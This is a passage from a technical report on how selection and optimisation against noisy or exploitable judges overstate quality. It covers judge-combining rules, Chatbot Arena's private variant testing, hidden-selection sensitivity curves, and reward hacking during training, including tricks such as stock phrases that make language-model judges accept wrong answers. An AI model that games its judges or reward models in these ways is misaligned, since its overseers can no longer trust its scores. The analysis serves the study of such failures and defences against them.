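Shrinkage pulls every score towards the mean, and pulls noisier scores more strongly, so it can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose quality has mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 3 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1.5, whereas a score of 2.5 with error variance 0.25 shrinks to 2.0. The second candidate is the better choice despite its lower score. Chernozhukov and colleagues' correction for estimated bounds similarly penalised imprecise estimates before picking one.

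The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. Once each score has been shrunk correctly, the winner's corrected score is right on average, however many candidates there were. But the formula needs a realistic value for $\tau^2$, and one usually estimates that from the spread of all the scores, which a reader who sees only the winning score doesn't know.

Hidden judges cause a different problem, because the reader can't tell whether a score came from a single judge or was the highest of several. Suppose again that quality and the judges' errors all have mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 1 from a single judge implies an expected quality of 0.5. If the 1 is the highest of three judges' scores, the expected quality is only about 0.1. The Bayesian correction can handle either case, but only if the company reports which it is.

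### A hundred answers and three judges

In the running case, the company usually makes both kinds of choice, because it has many candidate answers and several judges. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question. Their quality follows a standard normal distribution, so an average answer has quality 0 and the best of the 100 has quality 2.51 on average. Each of the three judges adds an independent standard normal error. The judges are very noisy, since half of the variance in each one's scores is error. The company combines the scores under some rule and picks the answer with the highest result.

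With one judge, the scores have variance 2, so the highest score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$. The winner's true quality averages half of that, 1.77. Averaging three judges' scores cuts the error variance to 1/3. The highest score then averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{4/3} \approx 2.90$, and the winner's true quality averages three quarters of that, 2.17.

The best-of rule is slightly harder to calculate because the highest of three normal errors isn't normal. It has mean 0.85 and variance 0.56. Treating it as normal gives a reported score of 3.98 and a true quality of 2.01. Numerical integration gives 4.04 and 1.93, since the highest error has a somewhat longer upper tail than a normal distribution. For the worst-of rule, the normal approximation gives a reported score of 2.29 and a true quality of 2.01, while numerical integration gives 2.24 and 2.06.

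| Rule | Reported score of the winner | True quality of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Average of three | 2.90 | 2.17 | 0.72 |
| Best-of | 4.04 | 1.93 | 2.10 |
| Worst-of | 2.24 | 2.06 | 0.17 |

When errors are independent and random, the best-of rule raises the reported score by 1.14 compared with averaging and lowers the true quality of the chosen answer by only 0.24. It even chooses better than a single judge does. The rule adds the same 0.85 on average to every answer's score, and adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. Errors distort the ranking only when they vary from answer to answer, and the highest of three errors varies less than a single error.

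Taking the highest score does little harm if a company only wants to pick its best answer and scores every answer the same way. The inflation matters more when the score itself has consequences. It makes a fixed pass mark easier to reach, and it makes a company that reports the highest of three judges' scores look better than an equally good company that used one judge.

The worst-of rule overstates the winner's quality only slightly, and this is partly luck. Taking the lowest of three errors makes scores too low by 0.85 on average, while picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers makes the winner's score too high by about 1.02, so the two nearly cancel. With only ten answers, the rule would understate the winner's quality.

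Shared errors reduce the advantage of averaging. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging gives a reported score of 3.24 and a true quality of 1.94, while the best-of rule gives about 3.96 and 1.86. The best-of rule's true quality is now only 0.08 lower, mainly because averaging has become worse. The best-of rule still overstates quality by about 2.1. Choosing among the judges raises the score less when their errors are shared, but an answer that all three overrate will score highly under any rule and can be picked over a better one.

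All these figures assume that the hundred answers existed before anyone scored them and that the errors are random. Training with a panel of judges, which a later section covers, breaks both assumptions.

### When a few errors are enormous

The bell curve makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that each judge, besides its usual errors, misreads one answer in a hundred at random and overrates it by 10 units. With 300 scores, at least one such mistake occurs 95% of the time, and an answer with a mistake then nearly always wins under the best-of rule. The reported score averages about 10.7, while the winner's true quality falls from 1.93 to about 0.6, so the rule now picks a much worse answer as well as overstating its score.

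Averaging doesn't solve this. If one of three judges overrates an answer by 10 units, the answer's average rises by 3.3, which is more than the 2.9 that the winner would normally score. Mediocre answers that one judge badly overrates therefore still often win. The median and the lowest score are much less affected by a single mistake of this kind.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the general theory for a single metric, the goal plus an independent error. They look at what happens to the goal as selection becomes stricter, for instance when one keeps the top 1% of cases by the metric, then the top 0.1%, and so on. The outcome differs with the tail of the error distribution:

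- With a normal goal and normal errors, stricter selection keeps improving the goal. Within the selected group, the correlation between metric and goal does fall to zero, but extremely slowly.
- With exponential errors, whose tail is thicker, and a goal that lies between 0 and 1, the expected goal rises and then stays flat. Beyond that point, stricter selection only finds larger errors.
- With *power-law* errors, where the probability falls only as a power of the size, and the same bounded goal, the expected goal rises and then falls again. In the limit, it returns to its level without any selection.

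The last result can look paradoxical, because a case with a huge error still scores higher on the metric if it does better on the goal. The explanation is that when a power-law error exceeds some large number $x$, it does so on average by an amount proportional to $x$. A case that does poorly on the goal needs a larger error to reach a high cut-off than one that does well. But the poor cases that reach it overshoot by more on average, so they end up higher on the metric. At extreme cut-offs, the goal hardly affects which cases reach them.

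Selection can do harm even when the typical error is tiny. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical examples, the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the goal's, so the metric and goal are almost perfectly correlated overall. The expected goal still rises close to its maximum and then falls sharply as selection gets stricter. For a bounded goal with power-law errors, they suggest that selection can start to do harm once it keeps a smaller fraction than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between metric and goal. For a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

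That limit doesn't apply everywhere. If the goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the error's, the metric gets more reliable at the top, because the most extreme scores come mostly from truly exceptional cases. If the error's tail is somewhat thicker, the metric can still start failing much later than the formula suggests.

### When errors depend on quality

The results above assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and adds a *benign* version of the law, in which the metric gradually stops being informative within the selected group but the goal still goes to its maximum. The normal case is benign as long as the goal varies more than the error.

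Suppose the goal has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$, and their covariance is $c$ (positive if better answers tend to receive more generous errors). When both are normal, the expected goal among cases with a metric above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m.$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.25$ and independent errors, 80% of a very high score reflects real quality. If judges overrate good answers ($c = 0.25$), this falls to 71%. If they are harsh on good answers and generous to bad ones ($c = -0.25$), it rises to 100%, so a very high score doesn't overstate quality. This is because an answer that scores very high despite harsh judging must be very good.

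Their second case is much worse for the person selecting, because the goal can't be negative and the error has a thick tail and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls to 0, its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the goal fell faster when the tail was *thinner*, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case. In their construction, a thinner tail makes a very large error an even stronger sign of a very low goal. So one has to know which answers get the large errors as well as how thick the tail is.

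Majka and El-Mhamdi also use "strong" more narrowly than El-Mhamdi and Hoang do, only for cases where the goal goes to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore classify a bounded goal with independent power-law errors as weak, since the goal only returns to its average.

It is unclear how often real judges have errors of this kind, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on the question. A scale from 1 to 10 caps the error at nine points, which prevents an absurd reported score but may not prevent a bad choice. A judge that gives a 10 to every answer of some odd type will still place those answers level with the best ones.

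### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented real case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. A 400-point lead corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning a vote against the lower-scored model.

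Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and then published only one. To identify these versions, they collected 5,864 pairings between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic groups. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

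They couldn't see the private scores, so they estimated the benefit with simulations. In one, a company draws variants from a family with an average score of 1200 and keeps the one with the highest score. According to the main text, 20 variants raise the best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for only 10 variants. These can't both describe the same simulation, because by the table above, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between the variants' scores and the second about 65. In another simulation, a company with a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger competitor that submits only one model.

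Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

The site's operators disagreed with much of this. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on the spread of the variants' scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the same simulation, adds that the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve instead of using the Bradley–Terry model. The published paper describes simulated votes and a Bradley–Terry fit, so the researchers may have revised the simulation without updating the summary box.

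LMArena estimates that picking the highest score from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each inflates it by about 11 points. This is plausible if the models are identical. Against opponents of about equal strength, 3,000 votes give a standard error of roughly 6 points. The highest of 50 such scores is on average 2.25 standard errors, or about 14 points, too high.

Much of the dispute is about how much of the top variant's lead to count as unfair. Suppose that 27 variants differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that noise in the votes adds a standard deviation of 6. The highest-scoring variant then scores about 42 points above the family average. About 38 of those points are real, meaning that voters would keep preferring that variant, and fewer than 4 are luck. Singh and colleagues count all 42 as an unfair advantage over a company that submitted one variant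 without testing it. LMArena counts only the luck as bias, and argues that helping companies find their best model is a good thing.

LMArena is right that the scores of 1069 and 1052 are within the normal margin of error, but this doesn't refute the complaint, because picking the highest score favors scores that noise has raised, even within that margin. Even a real gain in votes is only a gain on a proxy. The programmer Simon Willison thought the operators' first reply missed the main point, which is that a company can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, so the site rewards it for gaming the ranking.

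The version of Llama 4 that Meta first listed was already an example of the proxy problem. The operators described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. More votes would only have made its score more precise, not corrected it, because the score reflected what voters liked.

Fresh votes, cast after the release, correct for this luck because they played no part in the selection. If 3,000 private votes made a score 11 points too high, adding 3,000 public votes would reduce the overstatement to about 5.5 points. Discarding the private votes would remove it immediately. If more than ten versions of a model had been tested in parallel, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The site is now called Arena, and its current policy (Arena, 2026) is to mark any score from pre-release votes as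 preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive. Companies may still test several versions, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* confirms that they receive the results privately.

### How much hidden selection a lead can survive

On most leaderboards, an outsider doesn't know how many versions a company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many hidden tries it would take to undermine a published lead. They borrow the idea from Robert Rosenthal, who asked in his 1979 work on the "file drawer problem" how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

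The method compares a company's submitted model with one fixed competitor. A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions it could have contained, so each model's score has sampling error.

1. Divide the lead by its standard error to get $z$. If the company tried only one version, $z$ above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.
2. Suppose that none of the company's $k$ versions is truly better than the competitor. A false lead is then most likely if all $k$ are exactly as good as the competitor, so use that case.
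3. Choose two correlations. One, $\rho_w$, describes how closely the scores of the company's own versions move together under resampling of the questions. The other, $\rho_b$, does the same for a version and the competitor. The leads of any two versions then have the correlation
$$r = 1 - \frac{1 - \rho_w}{2(1 - \rho_b)}.$$
4. Calculate the probability that the highest of the $k$ leads exceeds $z$ by luck:
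$$P = E_H\!\left[\,1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - \sqrt{r}\,H}{\sqrt{1-r}}\right)^{k}\,\right].$$
Here $H$ is the luck that all the versions share. For a fixed $H$, the remaining errors are independent, so the $k$-th power is the probability that every lead stays below $z$. The formula then averages over $H$.
5. Find the largest $k$ for which this probability is at most 5%, and repeat for other values of $\rho_w$.

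The result is a *sensitivity curve*, which shows how many hidden tries a lead can survive for each assumed correlation between the company's versions. For example, the top model on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, led its competitor with $z = 2.61$. This lead survives up to 17 hidden tries if every pair of the company's versions has a correlation of at least 0.56, and up to 27 if the correlation is at least 0.689. The curve doesn't show how many versions the company actually tried.

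The assumed correlation has to be the lowest between any two versions. If a company has 26 near-copies and one very different version, the average correlation is high, but the different version still gives the company an extra chance of a lucky score.

Yang and Chen use 27 tries as a reference because of the Meta case, although that happened on a different leaderboard. With $\rho_b = 0.5$, the 27 tries have the following effect:

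| Lowest correlation between versions | $z$ needed for significance | Equivalent number of independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

For setting the significance threshold, the 27 correlated tries are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. A Bonferroni correction for all 27 would require a $z$ of 2.90. Correlation reduces the average overstatement even more. At a correlation of 0.86, the average overstatement is about what two or three independent tries would produce.

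Yang and Chen then applied the method to 394 claims from the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model from one company or group was better than the next model down from another. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be significant even without hidden selection, and the median $z$ was 0.17. Two of the other three leads lost significance after a correction for 27 tries with a correlation of 0.56. The third had $z = 3.26$ and passed the Bonferroni correction, but its model was too similar to the competitor's for the new method to apply.

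Given the figure of 391, most claims that one model ranks exactly one place above another have no statistical support, and hidden selection makes little difference to them. The figure doesn't show that a model near the top is no better than one in the middle, because neighbours in a ranking of nearly 400 models are bound to be close. A few clear leads can survive a good deal of selection. On the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model had $z = 3.01$ and passed every correction in the main comparison.

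The method's weakest point is the correlation, which nobody outside the company can measure. Even someone with full access can easily measure the wrong one. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small model and tested them on MMLU (14,042 questions from 57 subjects) and GSM8K (1,319 mathematics problems). Across all the questions, the versions had a typical correlation of about 0.9. But the ranking weights the two benchmarks equally, so the short GSM8K, where the versions agreed much less, contributes 91% of the sampling variance. The correlation of the ranking score was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions. A reader could justify either number, depending on whether a new edition of the benchmark would have new questions on the same subjects or new subjects as well.

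The standard error and the correlation with the competitor are also estimates, and they come from a model that someone selected. After allowing for this, Yang and Chen found that the top model's lead would survive 27 tries only if the versions tried had a correlation of at least 0.849 with one another, up from 0.689. The highest minimum correlation they measured in any comparable public family was 0.792. This doesn't show that the lead is false, since the company may have tried only a few versions, or very similar ones.

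A lead that passes shows only that at least one of the company's versions is truly better than the competitor, and that version may not be the one the company submitted. The method also requires the $k$ versions to be fixed in advance. If a company looks at its scores, changes the model to raise them and tests it again, the later versions depend on the earlier results, and the guarantee no longer holds.

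## How an optimiser finds the weakest proxy

A company that reads its scores, changes its model and tests it again is creating new options instead of picking among fixed ones. The changes may make the answers better, or they may only raise a judge's score. Both improve the measure, and an optimiser tends to end up with whichever is easier. The rule for combining the judges' scores determines how many judges the company has to fool, but doesn't affect how easy any one of them is to fool.

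### The cost of fooling a panel

Suppose an answer passes if its combined score reaches a threshold, and every judge would normally fail a worthless answer. Let $c_i$ be the effort needed to get judge $i$ to pass a worthless answer, measured in money, training time or failed attempts. Say $c_i$ is 3 for judge A, 4 for B and 1 for C, while producing a good answer, which all three judges would pass, takes an effort of 6.

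- Under the best-of rule, the company only has to fool the cheapest judge, at a cost of $\min_i c_i = 1$.
- Under the median, it has to fool the two cheapest, at a cost of 4.
- Under the worst-of rule, it has to fool all three, at a cost of 8.

Gaming therefore takes less effort than good work under the best-of rule and the median, but not under the worst-of rule. Whether it takes less effort under the average depends on how far a fooled judge's score can rise.

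The figure of 8 can be too high for two reasons. First, a judge may pass the worthless answer without any tampering. If A passes anything fluent, the company only has to fool B and C, which costs 5. Second, one trick may work on several judges. If $C(S)$ is the cost of fooling every judge in a set $S$ at once, then $C(S) < \sum_{i \in S} c_i$ whenever some of the work carries over from one judge to another. For example, if a single trick that costs 2 fools both B and C, and fooling A still costs 3, the total is again 5. Gaming is then cheaper than good work even under the worst-of rule.

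Tricks that fool one language-model judge can also fool others. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the errors that automated checkers make, reports that single symbols and stock opening phrases led judges from several developers to accept wrong answers, though some judges were much more vulnerable than others. Adding another judge with the same weakness makes gaming only slightly harder.

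Tricks can also interfere with each other. If B overrates short answers and C overrates long ones, fooling both may take more effort than the total needed to fool each separately, or be impossible. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists call two tasks *complements* if effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other, and *substitutes* if it raises that cost. A worst-of panel works best when the tricks are substitutes and a good answer satisfies every judge.

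### One, two and three exploited judges

In the next example, an average answer scores 0. An honest answer of quality 2 gets a 2 from every judge. A worthless answer of quality −1 gets a 9 from any judge it exploits and a −1 from the others.

| Answer | Scores | Best-of | Average | Median | Worst-of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worthless, exploits one judge | −1, −1, 9 | 9 | 2.33 | −1 | −1 |
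| Worthless, exploits two judges | −1, 9, 9 | 9 | 5.67 | 9 | −1 |
| Worthless, exploits three judges | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If one of the three judges is exploited, the best-of rule and the average rank the worthless answer higher. If two are exploited, the median does too. If all three are exploited, they share an error, and every rule fails.

The average fails only narrowly when one judge is exploited. If one of $k$ judges gives the worthless answer a score of $x$, the average exceeds 2 only if $x > 3k - 1$, which means more than 8 with three judges and more than 11 with four. Adding one sound judge or capping the scale at 7 would therefore have defeated the trick. Under the best-of rule, any score above 2 wins, no matter how many sound judges there are.

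In the earlier example with a hundred answers, the best-of rule made the choice only slightly worse because the errors were random. But once a model learns a trick in training that raises its score on C without improving the answer, it can use that trick in every answer, and the score may no longer depend on quality.

The worst-of rule is instead vulnerable to a judge that is too harsh. Suppose judge B wrongly gives the honest answer a −2, so its scores are 2, −2 and 2. The worst-of rule then ranks the honest answer below the worthless one that exploited one judge (−2 against −1), while the median still ranks the two correctly.

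### Splitting effort between two tasks

A measure can also go wrong without anyone fooling a judge. Suppose the company has one unit of effort to split between clear writing ($e_1$) and checking facts ($e_2$), so that $e_1 + e_2 = 1$. Judge A scores the writing as $3e_1$, and Judge B scores the accuracy as $e_2$. Readers need both, so let the target be $\sqrt{e_1 e_2}$, which is 0 if the company neglects either task entirely. An even split gives the highest possible target, 0.5.

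1. Under the best-of rule, the company can score 3 by putting everything into writing, or 1 by putting everything into facts. It chooses writing, and the target is 0.
2. Under the average, the score is $(3e_1 + 1 - e_1)/2 = 0.5 + e_1$. This also rises with every bit of effort moved to writing, so the target is again 0.
3. Under the worst-of rule, the score is the lower of $3e_1$ and $1 - e_1$. It is highest where the two are equal, at $e_1 = 0.25$, and the target is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$.

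The worst-of rule falls short of 0.5 because A's scores rise three times as fast as B's, so equal scores don't mean equal effort. Dividing A's score by three fixes this, but the best-of rule would still reward putting everything into one task. The average would then be 0.5 for every split, so the company would have no reason to prefer a good split to a bad one.

These results also depend on each unit of effort raising the score by the same amount. If returns diminish instead, with scores of $3\sqrt{e_1}$ and $\sqrt{e_2}$, the optimiser puts 90% of its effort into writing under the average and 10% under the worst-of rule.

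| Rule | Target with the original scores | Target with A's score divided by 3 | Target with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Worst-of | 0.43 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With diminishing returns, the worst-of rule does no better than the average. It overcorrects by drawing effort towards whichever score is hardest to raise. The best-of rule gives 0 in every column, because effort on a task is rewarded only if that task's score is the highest.

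*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pull towards extremes geometrically. In the settings it studies, an agent's possible behaviours form a polytope (a solid whose faces are all flat), and a reward is a linear function on it. Such a function always reaches its maximum at a corner. An average of several rewards is also linear, so its maximum is at a corner too. As optimisation gets stronger, the agent may at first improve on both the proxy and the target, then move to a corner where the target is lower.

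This happened in 19.3% of the experiments, which used small simulated environments and randomly generated rewards. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often it happens in practice, but it shows that a corner isn't always bad. If the target in the example had been $3e_1 + e_2$, putting everything into writing would have been right.

### What economists found about pay

The standard theory of this problem comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study a worker with several tasks whose employer sees only noisy measures of performance. Pay is a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of the measures, like the average rule, with bonus rates as the weights. In their main case, how hard the worker finds the job depends only on total effort, so the worker puts effort wherever an extra hour earns the most and works on two tasks only if they pay equally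 at the margin. If the employer can't measure one of two tasks, that task earns no bonus, and the worker puts all their effort into the other if it earns any bonus at all.

They use this to explain why home-renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can measure speed but not courtesy or attention to detail, and suppose the job is worthless without any of the latter. The best contract of this type then pays a fixed sum:

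1. With no bonus, the contractor still does as much work as he is happy to do anyway. He doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows the homeowner's wishes.
2. With a bonus for speed, he puts all his effort into speed, and the job is worthless.
3. With a penalty for speed, he puts no effort into it, which is also worse than the fixed sum.

The argument assumes that people do some work without a bonus. This may be reasonable for a contractor, but model training has no close equivalent to a fixed wage, because a model can't learn from a reward that never varies.

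When the tasks aren't perfect substitutes, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\, C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how quickly each task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ describes how effort on one task changes how hard it is to do more of the other.

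Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to the dispute over paying teachers for test results. The bonus should be smaller, and perhaps even negative, if teaching basic skills leaves less energy for teaching pupils to reason ($C_{12} > 0$), and larger if it makes reasoning easier to teach ($C_{12} < 0$). Supporters and opponents of such bonuses could therefore accept the same theory but disagree about the sign of $C_{12}$. The theory also suggests giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another.

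In the example with writing and facts, a designer could try to equalise the returns by giving A's score a weight of 1/4 and B's a weight of 3/4. The measure would then be 0.75 for any split, and a cooperative company could choose an even split. But if the weights are even slightly wrong, all the effort goes into one task.

In the model in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018), some workers find one task easier, others find the other easier, and only the workers know which type they are. No linear pay scheme with published weights gets both types to work on both tasks, even if workers can choose from a menu of contracts. A later section on design covers random weights, one possible remedy.

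*Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) models tasks that compete for a worker's effort but are most valuable to the employer in combination. The best pay scheme in the model gives large rewards only for success on several tasks. This is close to a worst-of rule and the reverse of a best-of rule.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI agents. Each aspect of quality $i$ has a true value $w_i$, and the evaluation gives it a weight $r_i$ if it measures it at all. The agent behaves as if it gave that aspect the weight

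$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation measures it,} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if not,} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the true objective, drives its behaviour. They prove that such an agent puts too little effort into what the evaluation leaves out. For example, suppose that two aspects are equally valuable, the evaluation measures only one of them, $w_i = r_1 = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 instead of evenly.

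Wang and Huang argue that this holds for any training method. But their proof assumes that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of this kind, and they leave experiments to future work. Their advice to measure more aspects of quality also depends on the combining rule. Under a best-of rule, a judge whose score isn't the highest has no influence on the measure, so measuring that aspect makes no difference.

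### Checks with two outcomes

When each check gives only a pass or a fail, the chances multiply as they did for the statistical bounds. Suppose each of $k$ independent checks wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability $f$ and wrongly rejects a good one with probability $r$.

- If any one pass is enough, the panel accepts a bad answer with probability $1 - (1-f)^k$ and rejects a good one with probability $r^k$.
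- If the answer must pass every check, the panel accepts a bad answer with probability $f^k$ and rejects a good one with probability $1 - (1-r)^k$.

Medical regulators face the same arithmetic when a drug trial measures several outcomes. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the American drug regulator, starts from a 2.5% chance that a useless drug succeeds on one outcome and an 80% chance that a useful one does. With $f = 2.5\%$ and $r = 20\%$, the formulas give:

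| Number of checks | Any pass is enough: bad accepted | Any pass is enough: good rejected | All must pass: bad accepted | All must pass: good rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4% | 0.06% | 36% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 0.8% | 0.002% | 48.8% |
| 10 | 22.4% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 89.3% |

A useful drug that has to succeed on two outcomes fails 36% of the time. The FDA recommends compensating with a larger trial, which has about a 90% chance of success on each outcome and brings the combined chance back to about 80%. It doesn't allow companies to loosen the test for each outcome instead. Stricter rules can therefore still accept most good work if the individual checks are better, but better checks cost money.

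The best rule for combining checks depends on which error is more common. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) has a language model check a proof several times and rejects the proof if any check finds an error. This worked much better than a majority vote, because the model often missed real errors but rarely reported a false one. Suppose each check independently finds a real error 20% of the time. A majority of five checks finds it only 6% of the time, while at least one of the five finds it 67% of the time. If each check also raises a false alarm on 1% of sound proofs, rejecting a proof when any of the five checks reports an error rejects about 5% of sound proofs.

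False alarms are often far more common than that. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models spot invented citations. When GPT-5.1 could look up each citation in databases, it tended to flag a citation as soon as one lookup found no match, so in effect a citation had to pass every lookup. It caught 96.7% of the bad citations, up from 83.7% without the lookups. But it flagged 47.8% of the genuine ones, up from 41.1%, and a person has to review every flag.

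Shared errors make the all-pass rule less safe than the formulas predict, as they did with the worst-of bound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) applies the formulas to three checks by one model, so the true risk there is probably well above $f^3$.

False rejections can cluster too. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well language models write programs that check an agent's work. In one batch of 222 such programs, about a third rejected every answer, right or wrong, and that third caused more than 93% of the false rejections. One program like this makes an all-pass panel reject everything, but it doesn't change an any-pass panel's decisions. It is easy to catch by running each checker on an answer known to be correct.

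An optimiser changes the calculation again, because $f$ describes answers that nobody designed to pass. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of containing a hole that the optimiser can find and use at will. With three independent checks, the chance that at least one has a hole is 66%, and the chance that all three do is 2.7%. The formulas are the same, but the probabilities now apply to how the checks were built rather than to individual answers. If one pass is enough and one check has a hole, every bad answer may pass, even if $f$ was tiny before training.

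### Adding a judge and repairing one

Adding a judge to a best-of panel can't make it stricter. For any answer,

$$\max(p_1, \dots, p_k, p_{k+1}) \ge \max(p_1, \dots, p_k),$$

so everything that passed before still passes. The new judge may rescue good answers that the others missed, which is why Huang and colleagues added a second checker for mathematics. But even a perfect new judge does nothing about a trick that already works on C, and a flawed one gives the optimiser another way in. Under a worst-of rule, an additional judge can only make the panel stricter, for good and bad answers alike.

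Repairing a judge helps, but often less than one would hope. In the first example, fooling A, B and C took 3, 4 and 1 units of effort, and a good answer took 6. If the company's engineers repair C so that fooling it takes 10, the effort needed to game the best-of rule rises only from 1 to 3, because the optimiser moves on to A. If they repair A as well, it moves on to B. Good work becomes the easiest option only after they have repaired all three. Under the worst-of rule, repairing C alone raises the effort needed for gaming from 8 to 17.

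Wang and Huang observe the same pattern in AI training, where new forms of gaming tend to follow each fix. In computer security, Böhme and Moore (2010) call it the "iterated weakest link" and illustrate it with card fraud in Britain. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell. Criminals instead withdrew cash with cloned cards at foreign machines that lacked the new protection, or used stolen card details for purchases that didn't require the physical card. The banks hadn't expected them to switch so quickly.

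Fixing weaknesses one at a time can still be sensible. Böhme and Moore model a defender who faces 25 possible threats and isn't sure which is cheapest for the attacker. With moderate uncertainty, a defender who must choose every defence at the start pays for 12 and suffers attacks in 2.4% of rounds. One who can add defences later starts with 9 and suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53% because the defender learns from the attacks where to spend.

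This strategy relies on the defender noticing the attacks. A bank notices when money goes missing, but a company whose model has learned to fool judge C sees only a rising score. That looks the same as progress unless someone measures the answers' quality another way.

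## Combining reward models and judges in training

Researchers test whether a rising score reflects better answers by checking whether scores from a stronger scorer, not used in training, rise too. Most of the evidence on combining judges in training comes from such experiments, so it is only as reliable as the stronger scorer.

### How training uses a reward model

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask people which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number $r(a)$, and the Bradley–Terry method, which Chatbot Arena also uses, turns the difference between two numbers into a predicted probability:

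$$P(a_2 \text{ preferred to } a_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a_2) - r(a_1))}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

Developers then use the reward model in one of two main ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score, and the model itself stays unchanged. A best-of rule, as this report uses the term, instead picks among several judges' scores for one answer.

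In reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 2023 experiments used an algorithm called PPO. A newer one, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces each according to how far its score is above the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's scores.

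Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$, so that training maximises

$$E[r(a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The *KL divergence* measures how much the trained model's distribution of answers differs from the original model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n sampling gives a divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further.

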